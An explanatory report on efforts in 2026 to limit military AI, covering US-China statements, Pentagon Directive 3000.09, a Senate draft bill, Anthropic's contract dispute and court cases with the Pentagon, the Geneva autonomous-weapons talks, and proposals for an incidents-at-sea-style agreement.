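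Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* reported that the Biden-Xi statement had led to little further progress by the time Xi met President Trump in Beijing in May 2026. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, China announced a dialogue on AI after that meeting, but the United States did not immediately confirm it. In September both governments announced the dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention nuclear weapons.

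Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would include a nuclear strike, so the agreement seems to reaffirm the 2024 statement and extend it to conventional war. But Bessent described the agreement in a television interview, and neither government has explained how it would work, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

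Other nuclear agreements are in worse condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House thinks agreement may now be more likely on AI in nuclear command than on other nuclear issues. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for future agreements to turn the principle of human control into practical safeguards.

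No state is likely to let a rival inspect its nuclear command software. Scharre argues that promises not to automate launch decisions are still worth having, because the United States would not want to automate its own even if another country did. It therefore gives up nothing by keeping such a promise. This argument is weaker for countries that doubt their ability to retaliate. Scharre would like Russia to join the United States, China, Britain and France in a common statement. Russia may be the hardest of the five to persuade, given its interest in nuclear-armed drones.

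## What limits on military AI exist, and would they work?

Most limits on military AI, like the promises about nuclear launch, are rules that a government sets for itself and polices itself. The most detailed of these rules is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Lawmakers, AI companies and diplomats have tried to add other limits. All of them face problems that civilian rules rarely do: outsiders can't see the systems, a system can kill before anyone corrects a mistake, and an enemy may exploit the limits.

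### The Pentagon's own rules

The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no fixed meaning. In a 2018 paper for talks in Geneva, the US government explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. People don't have to approve each shot, but they have to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. They can do that sensibly only if they can roughly predict what the weapon will do.

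One of the directive's more concrete requirements is that a weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. Suppose a loitering munition hunts rocket launchers in a region with one similar-looking civilian vehicle for every five square kilometres. It will encounter an average of 0.2 such vehicles if it searches one square kilometre, and five if it searches a square with five-kilometre sides. An officer could check the smaller area on a recent drone picture before launch. The limit also protects civilians if the detector has an undiscovered fault.

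The Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before full development begins. A second review comes before troops receive it, with the head of weapons buying replacing the head of research. The reviewers look at the weapon's test results, safeguards and legality.

Many weapons are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, belongs to the second group, so the review would not have covered it. The directive also excludes cyber weapons. Because it covers weapons rather than headquarters software such as Maven, little of it would have applied to the recommendation that reportedly preceded the Minab school strike.

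The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need. Such needs mostly arise in wartime, when an enemy is trying to make the weapon fail. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could also waive the directive's requirements, because they are policy, not law.

President Trump's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on September 3, 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to its rules.

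The directive's one advantage over every other limit is that its reviewers are cleared to examine secret weapons. It also requires tests against an enemy who adapts. But the reviewers depend on a testing office that has lost about half its staff. Outsiders also can't tell how strictly the reviewers apply the rules.

### What the Senate committee proposed

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn much of this policy into law, so that the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive it. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

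The draft explains what human judgement involves in more detail than the directive does. It requires that operators be able to supervise a system, receive enough data to monitor it, and intervene or end an attack. It also requires a fail-safe way to take manual control.

Jamming makes the rule on intervention hard to follow, because nobody can stop a drone that finishes its attack without a radio link. Engineers could program the drone to continue only against a target the pilot has already selected, and only for a few seconds, but whether that counts as a "method for intervention" would depend on how the Pentagon interpreted the law.

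The draft would also require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. These could be very useful for software like Maven. With a full record, investigators of the Minab strike could have seen which entry the software used, how old it was, and how long an officer looked at it. A neural network on an attack drone has no readable logic to record, but the drone could save its pictures, scores and software version. Because the drone destroys itself, it would have to transmit them before impact, and jamming may prevent that too.

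Members of Congress often don't know which incidents to ask about. The proposed repository of failures and near misses, even if classified, would give them something specific to ask for.

The draft would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from choosing the targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill on June 2. Neither the committee's ban nor the American and Chinese leaders' 2024 statement rules out software that shapes what a president believes is happening.

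The committee's draft is not yet law. The House passed its own version of the defence bill in July, and in October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still asking lawmakers to include strong rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published a negotiated text on December 8. The parts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on buying and testing weapons have sections on the autonomy of uncrewed boats, the leadership of the operational test office and a repository for test and evaluation. No section title in those parts mentions human judgement, target records or a register of failures. Those rules may be elsewhere in the bill, or the negotiators may have dropped them.

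### Anthropic's two refusals

A company that supplies AI can also set limits by refusing to sell it for certain uses. Anthropic tried this, which led to the largest public dispute so far over who decides how armed forces use AI.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The company relaxed its usual terms to allow them uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two.

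On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also mentioned that he could instead declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to provide it without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he made formal on March 3 under two laws.

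Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. It also objected to mass surveillance because AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to cover. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not a company, makes military decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon mainly argued that officials who answer to voters should decide how to fight, within the law. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said this raised concerns that the company might disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. The AFPI, a think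 tank that supports the administration's position, argued that a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

This argument is serious, because nobody elected Anthropic and a commander needs to know before a battle what the software won't do. But limiting the military to lawful uses restricts it less than it seems to, because no American law forbids autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses therefore agrees to whatever the policy later allows. Anthropic's terms would have added a limit that the Pentagon could not change alone.

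### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued over both designations. It won in California and lost in Washington.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | A narrower law on military purchasing | A broader supply-chain law of 2018 |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
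| Motive for the designation | Retaliation for criticising the government | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She pointed out that Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential only days before he called Anthropic a danger, and that officials kept negotiating with the company afterwards. MeriTalk reported that she also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

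The majority in Washington held that the 2018 law covers any supplier able to manipulate how its product works, even if it would do so for good reasons. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and ruin an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage and should not reach a contractor who openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

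The judges also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has. Lin found that the company can't access a copy of Claude once the government has installed it. The Washington majority replied that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use the same model forever. Both points are correct, and they suggest that the Pentagon could test each new version for unexpected refusals before installing it, a less drastic remedy than exclusion. The majority held that Hegseth didn't have to examine such alternatives for each use.

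The designation under the 2018 law is still in force, and Michael has said publicly that Anthropic remains a supply-chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

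### How far a supplier's limits reach

Even if Anthropic wins, limits like its own are weak inside a secret system. Lin's order describes the restrictions as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its models. The version for national security customers recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, so it would probably have learned of any violation from press reports.

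A supplier's refusal also does little if a competitor accepts the work. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised such concerns. By June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Several large suppliers would have more influence if they refused together, but the ruling makes refusing riskier for each of them.

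Drones mostly run small image-recognition programs, which dozens of companies can build. Anthropic's terms mattered more for planning and targeting software at headquarters, where the ban on autonomous warfare applied only if no person approved the strikes.

A supplier knows how its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' failure modes, not from second-guessing military operations. A government could use that knowledge without giving suppliers a veto by requiring them to report known faults to government testers, who would decide which uses to rule out.

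### The Geneva conference

Because company terms and American law bind only a company's customers and American forces, only an agreement between states could limit what rivals do to each other. For more than ten years, diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

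Their review conference in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, Jurist reported. The members instead told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. Most of the governments taking part said the laws of war were not designed for machines that choose targets.

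The United States preferred voluntary norms. In earlier rounds of talks, its diplomats had argued that autonomy could make attacks more precise and spare civilians, and that a ban might prevent those benefits. Russia raised procedural objections and said existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. It has also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. India has called a binding treaty premature.

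Russia is right that existing law applies. An army must distinguish civilians from soldiers whatever weapon it uses, and it must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. But the law doesn't specify how much an officer has to know about a weapon before releasing it, or how large an area the weapon may search. A new agreement could settle these details.

What a ban on autonomous weapons would prohibit depends on how it defines them. China has said it supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but in a 2022 paper it counted a weapon as unacceptable only if it is lethal, acts with no human involvement, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns to exceed human expectations. Probably no army wants such a weapon, so China could sign a ban of this kind and keep every drone it is developing.

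Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate for binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, because the members have agreed for the first time to draft a text by a deadline, but the states that blocked a treaty in November can do so again in 2028.

### Would a ban be realistic?

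Scharre doubts that a complete ban would work. In *Army of None* he found that the success of past attempts to ban weapons depended on how horrible a weapon seemed, how useful it was, and how many countries had to cooperate. In 1899 many states agreed not to use shells that spread poison gas, but they used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. Autonomous weapons are useful and easy to build, and a state could not be sure that its rivals had given them up, because inspectors would have to examine the software. He also noted that most of the countries asking for a ban were not leading military powers. He later told the Carnegie Council that it was still unclear whether states would agree on anything, and that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

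Campaigners reply that treaties can change behaviour without inspectors or unanimous support. Their best example is the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people, which members of the same Geneva convention adopted before any army had used such lasers widely. The United States, Russia and China all joined, and blinding lasers have not become a normal weapon. It matters for Scharre's argument, though, that armies had little need of these lasers, while a drone that can complete its attack despite jamming is far more useful.

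The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines is mixed evidence on whether weapons bans work. Campaigners and sympathetic governments negotiated it outside the Geneva convention to avoid a veto. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the United States hardly used these mines for decades afterwards, which suggests that a treaty can influence states that reject it. Then Russia laid them across Ukraine, and the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear a Russian invasion. The stigma against landmines lasted for years but weakened when governments thought they might need the weapon to survive.

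The two sides disagree less than the word "ban" suggests. The Red Cross would ban only autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and would limit the rest by type of target, area and duration. Scharre also considered a narrower ban, covering only autonomous weapons that target people, and thought states might accept it more easily. Armies need machine speed more against missiles than against infantry. Soldiers can also get out of a tank that a drone has recognised, but they have no similar way to avoid a weapon that targets people.

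Such a ban would still be hard to check. Troops required to turn off the infantry category in a drone's detector could turn it back on in the field, and an enemy that suspected this might do the same.

Events in 2026 mostly support Scharre's forecast that the leading military powers will refuse a binding treaty. They have not agreed even to negotiate one, and the war in Ukraine has made autonomy more valuable. The 98 willing states still have reason to pursue a treaty among themselves. It could bar their companies from selling cameras, chips or software for banned weapons, and it would give these states a shared definition of what they object to. But it would do little to restrain the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons against each other.

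### The Political Declaration

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding between rivals, and they require much less of states than a treaty does. The broadest one for military AI is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in February 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

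States that endorse the declaration agree to review new systems for legality and to have senior officials oversee the most dangerous uses. They also promise to give each system a well-defined purpose, test it throughout its life, and keep documentation that experts can audit. They should train its users to recognise its limits, partly to reduce automation bias, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. An early draft also included a commitment to human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, but this was removed from the final version.

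These rules are sensible, and they cover more than the Pentagon's directive because they apply to all military AI, including decision-support systems. An army that had followed them fully would not have approved a long list of targets after spending only 20 seconds on each name. But a state doesn't have to show anyone that it has followed them. A government could endorse the declaration, classify all its test results and halve its test office without formally breaking a promise.

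The declaration may do the most good among allies, who can share test methods and compare training. It also gives ministry officials something to cite when a commander wants to skip a test. It offers little reassurance between rivals, because the signatories' main rivals have not signed. It depends on American leadership, which is now less certain because the United States has become wary of international rules on military AI.

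### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz and Scharre proposed a narrower measure in 2021, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. They modeled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and harassing each other for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days.

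The 1972 agreement set rules for how American and Soviet ships should behave when they met, but didn't limit the size of either navy. Captains had to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions, and not aim guns or missile launchers at passing ships. The two navies also met every year to review recent incidents. Serious incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

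One of its rules forbids crews to shine searchlights at the bridge of a passing ship. In the earlier example of an escalating accident, an autonomous patrol boat mistook a searchlight for gunfire. A modern agreement could keep that rule and add others for uncrewed boats. They might have to identify themselves with a light or radio signal, keep a minimum distance from other countries' ships, and stay out of certain waters. If one fired by mistake, its owner would have to report the error at once, which would give the other government some reason to believe that nobody had ordered the attack.

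Such an agreement is easier to check than a ban because each navy can see whether the other's boats keep their distance, and neither has to reveal its software. It would therefore work about as well for secret systems as for public ones, as long as they operate where a rival can watch them. Programmers could also make a boat keep its distance more reliably than they could give it a diplomat's sense of when to hold fire.

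The main weakness of rules for uncrewed boats is that states could deliberately exploit them. If a rival knows that an uncrewed boat must turn away from other vessels at 500 metres, it can send fishing boats to push the boat out of a disputed strait. A state could also fire on purpose and report a software fault. To discourage false excuses, the parties could require the boat's owner to hand over its recordings within a few days and compensate the victims. States would resist sharing recordings that revealed how their sensors work, but a video of the encounter and a log of the boat's movements might be enough.

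A hotline helps only if officials use it, and India reportedly did not use its own after it accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could carry the first reports under an agreement of this kind, and annual meetings like those the American and Soviet navies held during the Cold War would help officers learn whom to call. These measures are meant for patrols and near misses before a war, and would not restrain either side once one had begun.
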